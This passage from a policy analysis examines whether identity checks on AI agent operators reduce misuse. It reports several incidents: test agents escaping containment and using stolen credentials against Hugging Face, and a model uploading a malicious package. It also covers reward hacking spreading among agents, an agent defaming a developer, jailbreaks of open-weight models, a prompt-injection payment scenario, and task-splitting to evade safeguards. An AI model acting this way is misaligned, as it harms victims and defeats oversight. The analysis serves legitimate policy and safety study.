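If the EU ends up with full verification, countries without it could get more of the scams. In the invented campaign, if four of the five countries had a rule, the scammer would spend the whole $1,000 in the fifth, which would see five times as much of the scammer's advertising as before. Meta's staff warned in notes for its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that regulators in such countries would probably then introduce their own rules. Displacement could therefore help verification spread, though people in the last countries to act would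 be exposed to more scams in the meantime.

### Age checks and the sites that ignored them

From January 2023, when Louisiana's law took effect, a growing number of US states required websites with a large share of pornography to check that visitors were adults. The largest site, Pornhub, complied, but in most of these states it did so by blocking local visitors instead of checking their ages. Other large sites ignored the laws.

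Lang and colleagues (2025, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*) used Google search data to see where people went in states with age-verification laws. They used synthetic control, which meant comparing each state that had a law with a weighted mix of states that did not, chosen so that searches in the mix had followed a similar course before the law. They registered their plan in advance and repeated the analysis with many different choices of method, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result.

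Three months after the laws, searches for the largest complying site were 51% lower than the comparison predicted. Searches were 48.1% higher for the largest non-complying site and 23.6% higher for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be somewhere else.

The rise of 48.1% doesn't cancel the fall of 51%, because the two sites started with different numbers of searches. Let *r* be the number of searches for the non-complying site before the law, divided by the number for the complying one. The share of the lost searches that reappeared at the non-complying site is then

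$$\frac{0.481\,r}{0.51} \approx 0.94\,r$$

The share of lost searches that reappeared at the non-complying site was 47% if that site started with half as many searches as the complying one, and 94% if it started with the same number. Lang and colleagues think the laws probably reduced the total somewhat, but that people adapted mainly by moving to sites that did not check ages.

Search data leaves out part of the displacement. When someone already using a VPN searches for the blocked site, the search can appear to come from another state or country, so it isn't counted in the state where the person lives. People who know a site's address don't need to search for it. Searches also don't show a person's age, so the study can't show whether the laws kept children away, which was their purpose.

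The comparison with AI agents is also loose. Most of the people searching were presumably adults looking for something lawful, and many may have avoided the check, where there was one, for privacy. Their behaviour shows how readily ordinary people switch to a free alternative that is easy to reach.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Coverage | How hard it was to move | Where the rule applied | Elsewhere |
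|---|---|---|---|---|
| .cn names, 2009 | New names under one ending | Easy, since a new name cost little | Spammers almost stopped registering | Move to .ru, total spam unchanged |
| .dk names, 2017 | Danish holders and riskier foreign ones | Easy, but perhaps with some loss of shoppers' trust | Suspected scam shops down 85% | Nobody reported looking |
| Advertisers in Taiwan and Singapore | All advertisers reaching one country | No effort, since Meta's system moved the ads | Scam ads down by up to 29% in Meta's tests | More of the blocked ads, amount unpublished |
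| Adult sites in US states | Local visitors, on sites that obeyed | A new search or a VPN | Searches for the complying site down 51% | Searches for a non-complying site up 48.1%, for VPNs up 23.6% |

Displacement appeared in all three cases where someone checked for it. The Danish result is the most encouraging of the four, but it is also the only one with no measurement of what happened elsewhere.

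The evidence on adult sites has the best published design, with a comparison group and a preregistered plan, but it measures searches rather than harm. The Chinese case comes closest to measuring total misuse, although the price changed at the same time. Meta probably had the best data, from experiments on its own users in several countries, but outsiders know the results only from documents that Reuters saw. The finding that Meta's system was sending scams to other countries is probably sound, because Meta had little reason to exaggerate it.

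Each rule that led to measured displacement covered only a small part of a larger market. Spammers could use other domain endings, advertisers could reach Facebook users in other countries, and people looking for pornography could visit other sites. These cases don't show that verification would fail if it covered the whole market. Partial coverage may still help, since people in Taiwan seem to be losing much less money to fraud, even if people elsewhere are seeing more of the scams.

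The advertising case suggests an easy improvement for AI agents. When an operator fails a check that one country requires, a company with customers worldwide can suspend the operator's account everywhere, instead of only switching off the agents that work in that country. The operator would then have to find another company, which takes at least some effort, whereas the scammers on Meta did not have to do anything.

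## Unverified models and services as an alternative route

How much effort a refused operator needs to continue depends on the alternatives, which include AI companies that don't ask for ID, open-weight models run on rented or private machines, and services in other countries. No published study has followed AI users after an identity check, so nobody knows how many of those refused switch, return under another name or give up. The evidence on the fifth premise is therefore indirect and covers how good the alternatives are and what offenders did when AI companies banned them.

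### Where a refused operator can go

Some don't need to go anywhere, since an operator who fails a check for extra access can usually keep using the ordinary models.

Moving to a competitor is nearly as easy. The Beijing co-founder who lost access to Claude Code switched to OpenAI's Codex. The new company can watch for misuse and ban the account, but it doesn't know what the operator did on the previous service unless the two companies share records.

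An operator who wants less supervision can pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model. If that host closes the account, another can supply the same model. The operator can also rent chips and run a private copy. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 320 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the model) and a licence that lets anyone use and alter it. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 320 gigabytes, so it needs at least four 80-gigabyte data-centre chips, and in practice a few more. Few people own such chips, but many companies rent them out by the hour.

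A model small enough for a home computer gives the operator the most privacy and the least capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models that fit on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the best models.

| Route | What the operator loses | Who can still see or stop the misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Another closed-model company | Little, if its model is as good | That company |
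| A host that runs open-weight models | Some months of progress | The host, if it looks |
| Rented chips with a private copy | The same, plus time to set it up | The chip owner sees the payment and the amount of use, but not normally the requests |
| A home computer | Up to a year of progress, and speed | Only the services and people the agent contacts |
| A company in another country | Depends on its model | That company, though foreign police may not get its records |

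The developer of a closed model can monitor requests, improve its filters, ban users or withdraw the model. Once a model's weights are public, its developer permanently loses control over copies that other people run, as the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Training a model to refuse doesn't replace these controls. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks it set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Z.ai added more protection to GLM-5.3, but in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past it in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that never worked on Claude with its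 safeguards on. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. When DeepSeek's model refused a task, AISI could usually get it to comply by asking again.

### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the general gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For a given open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for models of different ages.

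On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These gaps grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi's gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on the index was GLM-5.3, whose score closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The two figures differ partly because they measure different skills, and partly because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public in October.

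AISI's tests from July 2026 show that the gap also depends on the length of the task. On 70 short exercises, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short exercises.

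An operator who switches to an open model may lose more capability than these figures show. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind when the questions were public, but eight to ten months behind when they were private. Developers can train a model on public questions, or on very similar ones, which raises its score more than its usefulness.

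Even so, the gap is short compared with the time governments take to write rules. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Claude Mythos 5. About five months later, anyone in the world could download the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, although neither model completed the hardest one.

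### Cheaper, but less dependable

Price is no obstacle to switching. AISI used the developers' advertised prices to estimate the cost of a run of 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which companies measure use) on the simulated network. The run would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the least capable of the four. The real costs may differ because AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed one, and that both kinds could do tasks that take a person less than eight hours.

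An operator who takes this route gives up some reliability. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 succeeded at attacks with several stages but broke its instructions in separate tests. A criminal may not mind an agent that cheats, but an agent that ignores instructions can alert the victim or lose the money.

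Small differences in reliability matter most in long tasks. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, and a strong model gets each step right 99% of the time while a weaker one does so 95% of the time. If one mistake ruins the attack, the strong model succeeds in 72% of attempts and the weaker one in 19%. With five attempts, the weaker model succeeds at least once about 66% of the time. Switching to the weaker model is therefore a small setback for an operator who can try again for a few dollars, but it greatly reduces the chance of success for one who gets a single attempt at a well-defended target.

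### Which misuse a check can delay

Spam, routine fraud and impersonation need little more than fluent text and some patience. A million messages of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $12 at AISI's estimate of $1.19 per 100 million tokens with DeepSeek's model. Generating text costs more than reading it, and AISI's runs probably involved a lot of reading, but even at 20 times the price the messages would cost under $240. An identity check at an AI company can do little to prevent this, because an open-weight model from last year can already write a convincing fake message from a bank, and a better model may not earn the scammer much more.

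An identity check can delay work that only the strongest models do well, such as finding unknown flaws in well-tested software or running a long break-in without human help. The delay lasts roughly until an open-weight model catches up, if operators can't borrow a verified account before then. SaferAI's results suggest that the same is true of dangerous biology, where GLM-5.2 was also only a few months behind.

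Some of this harder work is already possible without an account at a closed-model company. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Mozilla's Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 per release. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. Firefox users who visited a malicious page could have lost files from their computers.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, doubts that losing this delay is a disaster. A criminal with the Firefox attack would still have to get victims to visit the page. Lambert had argued in early autumn that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, and that releasing Claude Mythos openly in April would have sped up existing trends without creating a new kind of danger. After a subsequent wave of serious software flaws that people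 called "Black October", Lambert still largely holds this view but is "nervous about it". If Lambert is right, checking the users of the strongest models prevents less harm than its supporters hope, because much of the harm would have happened anyway and defenders could mostly cope with it.

### What offenders use, and whether they come back

AI companies' own reports are the best evidence of which models criminals choose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the most notable operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. The offenders used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and apart from one case of distillation, none of the operations involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic attributes the absence of hacking cases on those two models to safeguards that make them much less useful to attackers, so the pattern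 is weak evidence about the effect of identity checks.

The ordinary models were enough to do serious damage. Suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. One French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, mostly connected with European politics. By AISI's measurements, GLM-5.2 already matched some of the Opus models available in this period, so offenders could probably have done much of the same work with a downloaded model.

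Yet many of them went to some trouble to keep using Claude. The activist ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, switching between them to blend in with their owners' traffic. People running propaganda operations used rotating accounts, foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying but failing to reach an unreleased Claude model. Stolen access costs almost nothing, which may explain some of this persistence, but the criminal who attacked the AI companies clearly wanted a stronger model than the ones already available.

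Law-abiding users who are barred behave similarly. After Anthropic excluded them, Chinese companies including ByteDance reportedly kept using Claude through foreign subsidiaries, Microsoft's cloud and private networks, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. They could easily have used Chinese open-weight models instead, and so could customers in China who buy Claude through resellers. At least for programming, many people would rather get around a ban than switch to those models.

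OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) noted that some groups OpenAI had banned used other companies' models alongside its own. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described malware, used by Russian military hackers against Ukraine, that requested commands from Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The malware reached Qwen through the hosting site Hugging Face, probably with stolen access tokens. Qwen was a modest model even then, but it only had to supply a few lines of code for collecting files.

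Most offenders' needs seem closer to that than to the Mythos class. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds used Claude to develop malware and a similar share to disguise files or code, while only 54 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. But the share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second, partly because more users wanted help during live break-ins.

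Guru and colleagues also found that the most dangerous offenders stood out for the software they built around the model to let an agent carry out many steps in a row. Offenders can download such frameworks, including PentAGI, and can probably connect them to a different model without starting again, which should make switching models easier over time.

None of this evidence shows how often offenders switch. Guru and colleagues count accounts, and one person may have had several. An AI company also can't see offenders who never use its models, or who switch to running one on their own computer, so its reports will make closed models look more important to crime than they are. There is good evidence that some banned offenders come back and that some use several models, but it can't show what a passport check would add.

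### Reserving risky capabilities for verified users

Since operators who are refused an ordinary model can find one almost anywhere, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly use identity checks to protect capabilities that are hard to get elsewhere. At Anthropic, software checks each request to its most capable models and blocks prohibited work, such as writing ransomware. Only people in the Cyber Verification Program can use the models for work that is common to attackers and defenders. Everyone else can still use them for other things, so honest users have little reason to leave.

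Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview even more tightly, giving it only to trusted defenders from April 2026 through its Project Glasswing programme. According to Fasano and colleagues, these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before criminals had access to a similar model. About five months after Anthropic's announcement, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider comparable to Mythos Preview at building attacks.

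Those months help only if people repair the flaws in time, and the Firefox case shows that even a published fix can leave users exposed. Suppose unrestricted access to a new model would lead to 100 serious break-ins a month, and restricting it prevents 80 of them each month for five months, or 400 in total. Most of that gain is permanent if defenders have repaired the flaws by then, but otherwise attackers may carry out many of the 400 later.

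Z.ai delayed its own model for a much shorter time, giving selected security partners access in controlled environments and holding back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai objects to permanent restrictions because they leave a few closed-model companies in control of defensive tools that small security teams and open-source developers also need. This is a drawback of trusted access. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve their more powerful security tiers for organisations, so a volunteer who maintains a widely used program alone may have to wait for the open-weight version, which attackers get on the same day.

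### Checking who rents the chips

If refused operators run open-weight models on rented chips, a government could require the chips' owners to check their customers. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, keep details such as addresses and means of payment, and report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule when the Biden administration left office a year later.

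That proposal's identity check would have covered small customers, since it applied to anyone abroad who opened an account, but it left out cloud companies with no American connection. It would also have had the same problems as checks at AI companies, because someone who can rent a verified Claude account can also rent a verified cloud account. The duty to report training would hardly have affected misuse of existing models. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for months, while running a copy of GLM-5.3 takes a handful of chips for as long as the attack lasts, so the work looks like any other small customer's.

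A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips intended for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips remotely in other countries without importing them. The rule is aimed at large customers, so an individual who rents eight chips for an afternoon is unlikely to be affected.

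It could still affect misuse indirectly by slowing the release of open-weight models. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times (November 2026). If each new model starts two months behind closed models and falls a day further behind every day, the average gap is five months with six months between releases and eight months with a year between them. But American companies also release open-weight models. Amazon's Ergo, already released, is about six months behind, so for now even a complete stop to Chinese releases would only widen the overall gap between open-weight and closed models from about three months to six.

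### Whether partial coverage still helps

Verification can reduce misuse even if other routes stay open. Many people who misuse agents are lazy, impulsive or technically unskilled, and some will give up if the most convenient service refuses them. Banned users keep trying to use Claude, which also shows that the alternatives are worse in ways that matter to them. Attacks that move to weaker tools may each do less harm, and if the best models stay ahead, a check on those models will always delay some misuse.

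However, the operators who do the most damage are the least likely to give up, and the capability gap doesn't account for the information lost when they move. Anthropic often sees a propaganda campaign while the operators are still planning it, before any social network could notice. It bans the accounts, learns how the operation works, and passes information to the authorities and other companies. An operator who has moved to a private copy of Kimi leaves no such record with a provider. If they would have done much the same harm with either model, the move leaves the public worse off because nobody is in a position to interrupt the operation.

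The balance between these effects depends on the type of misuse. For an attack that requires the newest model, refusing access seems clearly better than monitoring, because the operator has no equally good alternative and a single success could do great harm. For scams and spam, an AI company may do more good by giving suspicious operators access with low usage limits and monitoring them closely than by demanding a passport and driving them to a model that nobody monitors.

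## Accountability when one person runs many agents

When an operator stays with a company that checks identities, the company has their name on record. The sixth premise is that this record leads to a sanction, even when one person runs hundreds of agents that each do only a little harm.

### From a harmful act to a sanction

Before an operator faces punishment, somebody has to notice the harm, and an investigator has to trace it to a credential such as a verified account. The holder of that credential has to be the person responsible, the law has to be able to reach them, and somebody with the power to punish them has to act. Multiplying the chances of these five steps gives the chance of a sanction. In an invented case, they might be:

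| Step | Without verification | With verification |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the harm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| An investigator traces it to a credential | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| The holder is the culprit | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The law can reach the holder | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Somebody acts | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All five | 0.3% | 1.35% |

Verification makes a sanction 4.5 times as likely, but almost 99% of harmful acts still go unpunished. In the earlier refund scam, where the operator gained $400 and risked a $5,000 penalty, verification would raise the expected penalty from $15 to about $68.

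The table assumes that verification doesn't change who holds the credentials. If fraudsters start renting other people's credentials in response, the holder might be the culprit in only 10% of traced cases instead of 60%, and the chance of a sanction would fall to about 0.23%. That is lower than without verification, unless investigators keep using device and payment records as well.

Running many agents can work against the operator, though. If someone commits 100 frauds through one account, an investigator has to trace the account only once, and somebody has to notice and act on only one of the frauds. With the table's figures, this operator has about a 27% chance of eventually facing a sanction with verification and 6% without it. A shared credential also lets investigators combine complaints that are too small to pursue separately. But somebody has to collect those complaints, and an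 operator who spreads the frauds over 100 rented names avoids most of this risk.

### How often fraud leads to a charge

The invented figures are not unusually pessimistic. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* reports that the national reporting centre and two industry bodies recorded 1,225,778 frauds in the year to March 2025. Police forces received 50,715 of these for investigation, about 4%, and charged or summonsed a suspect in 5,530 cases. That is one charge for every 222 recorded frauds, although some of the charges relate to frauds from earlier years.

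For crimes with a direct victim, such as theft and assault, the charge rate in the same year was 6.3%, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026). There are no newer figures for fraud because the police are moving to a new reporting system. Many victims never report fraud. The Office for National Statistics estimated from a survey that there were 4.2 million frauds against individuals that year, which would put the charge rate nearer 0.1%.

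How much verification would help depends partly on whether these cases fail because police cannot identify a suspect. Of the frauds that police forces closed that year, 12,552 had no identified suspect. In another 18,484, police had a suspect but not enough evidence, or the victim did not want to continue. So at this stage, known suspects avoided a charge more than three times as often as they faced one.

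However, police forces receive a fraud case only when it has a viable lead, so these cases are easier than average. A name on file could supply leads for some of the other 96%. If every recorded fraud had ended the way the closed cases did, about 13% would have led to a charge, or roughly 158,000 charges a year. That would be a large improvement, but nothing suggests that the police and courts could handle that many. The Home Office also attributes the low rate to problems that a name would not solve, such as gangs that work from other countries.

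American figures are similar but older and less reliable. In *To Catch a Hacker* (2018), Eoyang, Peters and colleagues counted between 871 and 927 arrests for computer crime in 2016, against 298,728 complaints to the FBI's internet crime centre, a rate of 0.3%. They estimated that the true rate could be as low as 0.05%, since only about one victim in six reports a cybercrime. Both rates are probably too low, because the complaints cover every kind of internet crime, while most of the arrests they counted were for hacking. Complaints have more than tripled since then. The FBI received over a million in 2025, with losses of about $21 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*.

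If police already lack the time to pursue named suspects, verification will mostly give them a longer list. It could still help them choose cases by showing when many complaints involve the same person, since someone linked to 500 complaints deserves more attention.

### The operator who wasn't watching

The operator's name is useful for different things depending on how the harm happened. The operator may have intended it or been careless. An outsider may have hijacked the agent by planting instructions in something it read. Or the agent may have done something nobody asked for.

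One case from early 2026 could fit several of these categories. An agent called MJ Rathbun offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, rejected it. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a long post attacking him. The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

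*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's own account on The Shamblog, includes the operator's statement. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work, and usually replied to its questions with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

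Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. Even in the first case, the operator may have written the combative lines in the personality file, or the agent may have added them itself, since it could edit the file.

The operator's verified name would have been the same in every version, so an investigator would need the operator's messages and the file's edit history to find out which one is true. The operator had also switched between several AI companies so that none of them could see everything the agent did. With passport checks, each company would have known the operator's name but still seen only part of the agent's activity.

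With the operator's name, Shambaugh could still have asked them on the first day to stop the agent, or sued. The operator was apparently a hobbyist with a reputation to protect, and might have supervised the agent more closely if complaints had been certain to reach them. Of the cases here, this is the one where verification would most plausibly have reduced the harm.

The Shambaugh case also supports keeping the operator's name private. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but did not publish them because he did not want to start a witch hunt. If the operator had been verified, GitHub, where the agent was active, could have forwarded a complaint without making the operator's name public.

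### Agents that nobody told to attack

The operator in the Hugging Face breach was OpenAI, one of the best-known AI companies in the world. It was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents eventually joined the attack.

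On 10 July, one agent collected 14 login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and shared them with the other agents. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and the company connected the agents to the intrusion the next day.

If Hugging Face had required every account holder to show a passport, the names on those 14 accounts would have belonged to innocent users. An agent-ID rule would have helped only if the agents had shown their own IDs, and agents that had broken out of a closed environment had no reason to do so. A perfect ID would have pointed to OpenAI by 16 July instead of 20 July, which would have been useful after a break-in.

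But OpenAI had the information it needed much earlier. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know what this meant. OpenAI also had monitoring software that reads models' written reasoning, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The weakest step was therefore noticing the harm, and verification does not help with that.

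The same is true of the incidents Anthropic disclosed. After the OpenAI breach, it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had been instructed to attack a fictional target and wrongly told that they had no internet access. Anthropic was the known operator throughout, but neither of the two victims it had contacted by the time of the report had noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from a test in January.

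One of these incidents does suggest that identity checks can stop an agent that is acting on its own. Claude Mythos 5 tried to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software. It needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It couldn't get a phone number, even after looking for ways to pay for one, but it then found an email provider that didn't require one. An agent without human help can't hold up a passport and take a selfie, so a strict identity check at PyPI would probably have blocked this route. The OpenAI agents got around that problem by using other people's logins, so such a check would have to protect existing accounts as well as new ones.

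PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, without identifying who was responsible. By then, 15 systems had downloaded and run it. Holding a new account's first package until the scan finished might have prevented this, and would not have required the account holder's name.

Having a known and solvent operator did matter afterwards. Both companies told the victims, stopped the tests and paid for long investigations, which an anonymous operator would have had little reason to do. But even with every transcript available, Anthropic changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. In September it concluded that the models had also behaved badly, by explaining away evidence that their targets were real and taking reckless risks to finish the task. A court with only a name and a server log could not have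 told these explanations apart.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has documented 44 incidents in which large AI companies' agents faked results, escaped from the environments built to test them or did things their users had not wanted, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Most known cases come from developers that study their own agents closely, so they don't show how often this happens to ordinary operators, who may never find out.

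### Agents that take orders from strangers

A hijacked agent puts the wrong person under suspicion even when its credentials are genuine. For example, a small firm's agent might read incoming email and pay invoices. An attacker could send it a message with hidden text telling it to change a supplier's bank details, so that it pays the next invoice into the attacker's account. The record would then show the victim as the verified operator of an agent that had valid permission to pay invoices and made a payment within the usual limit.

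Verification could trace the attacker only if it covered everyone who can write something an agent might read, including emails, web pages and product reviews. That would be a much broader rule than one for people who run agents. The receiving bank account is a better lead, because a bank should already have checked who opened it.

The OpenAI incident includes a real example of the underlying weakness, although the instruction came from another agent, not an outsider. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not attack real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the shared message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and continued. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

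Verification could also help by letting the agent check who is instructing it. If the operator has to sign any new permission, as in the delegation scheme of South and colleagues, the agent's software can refuse to pay a new account until it has a valid signature. This check has to run in ordinary software outside the AI model, like the access limits that South and colleagues recommend.

### When good agents learn bad habits

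An operator might test an agent carefully and still be surprised by what it does around other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and the instructions forbade them to write code just to pass it.

In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In a team, where agents could see a record of each other's work, 94% cheated once the record showed that a teammate had cheated and passed the automatic check. Cheating also spread when it was caught. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat still copied it.

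Something similar happened at Google DeepMind, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. One of the agents working on mathematical proofs found a way to make the grading software accept false ones. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs.

In these cases the operator had explicitly forbidden the behaviour, so the fear of being named would not have changed the instructions, though it might have led to more careful preparation. Vaid found large differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, while several OpenAI models usually copied the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, warnings from honest agents reduced the share that cheated after three rounds from 30% to 12%.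 An operator who expects to answer for the results has a reason to choose a model less likely to copy cheating, test agents in groups, and hide one agent's rejected work from the others.

It is uncertain how far this applies outside programming. Every task had a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Cheating carried over to a new problem in one experiment, but when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Still, the cheating rate rose from 7% in solo tests to 94% in a team, so it is hard to say that an operator who tested one agent has shown reasonable care.

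Agents may also learn from other people's agents. If an agent learns a refund trick from a stranger's agent on a shared forum, the name on file is that of the operator whose agent copied the trick. Vaid did not test agents with different operators, but nothing in the results suggests that ownership affects whether one agent copies another.

### Copies, subcontractors and the limits of watching

An agent's ID also has to remain useful after operators copy or merge agents. Hadfield and colleagues want an ID system to record which agent came from which and what each had permission to do, so that investigators can check. This works reasonably well for simple copies, which can share the original's operator. Merged agents are harder to handle. If two companies combine their agents and the resulting agent commits fraud, the record identifies both companies but doesn't determine how much each should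 pay.

When agents hire other agents, the chain of operators gets longer. A customer's AI travel agent might hire a booking agent from one company, which hires a translation agent from another, which leaks the customer's passport. The customer operates the travel agent but may not know who operates the other two. Each operator in the chain would need to know who runs the next agent and pass on only the permissions the task requires, which in this case would exclude access to the passport for the translation agent.

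Splitting a crime into small tasks can also hide it from the agents and companies involved. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that divided a campaign among sub-agents to get around safeguards. A request to list a network's computers or write a login script can look harmless alone. If every sub-agent's ID led to the same operator, a company could examine the requests together, which is a good reason to link the IDs even if nobody looks up the operator's name.

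People can't watch agents at scale, though this is the obvious duty to impose on a named operator. If an operator runs 50 agents that each perform 2,000 actions a day, reviewing each action for ten seconds would take about 278 hours a day, which is full-time work for 35 people. Hugging Face had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events to understand one weekend's intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

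Software can do some of the monitoring. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI's staff must now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But an agent that acts once a second performs 1,800 actions in that time. Monitors also make mistakes. Anthropic tested new software that reads models' reasoning after the event and found that it would have missed the PyPI attack, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the attack as unreal.

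Most of the duties an operator can realistically carry out come before the agent starts. They include choosing the model, restricting what the agent can reach, setting limits, keeping a log that the agent can't alter, and making sure somebody can switch the agent off. A regulator can check these things without deciding whether the operator should have spotted one particular action among tens of thousands.

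### Who should pay

Courts can make a known operator compensate victims, and they use two main rules to decide when. Under fault-based liability, operators pay only if they failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they pay for the harm their agents cause even if they were careful.

Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove that the operator was careless, which is difficult when the operator holds all the logs. Strict liability also covers harm caused by the agent's own conduct, even though the operator may have done nothing careless. It makes operators consider whether to run an agent at all, as well as how carefully to run it.

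An invented example shows this last advantage and what happens when victims can't recover their losses. An agent earns its operator $30 a month and causes an average of $50 of harm to others. Limits that cost $10 would reduce the harm to $25. Even with the limits, the agent causes a net loss, because the $10 cost and the $25 of harm add up to more than the $30 it earns. The operator cares only about money, and a court would count the limits as reasonable care.

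| Share of harm that victims recover | Operator's best choice under fault-based liability | Operator's best choice under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Run the agent with limits | Don't run the agent |
| 30% | Run the agent with limits | Run the agent without limits |
| 10% | Run the agent without limits | Run the agent without limits |

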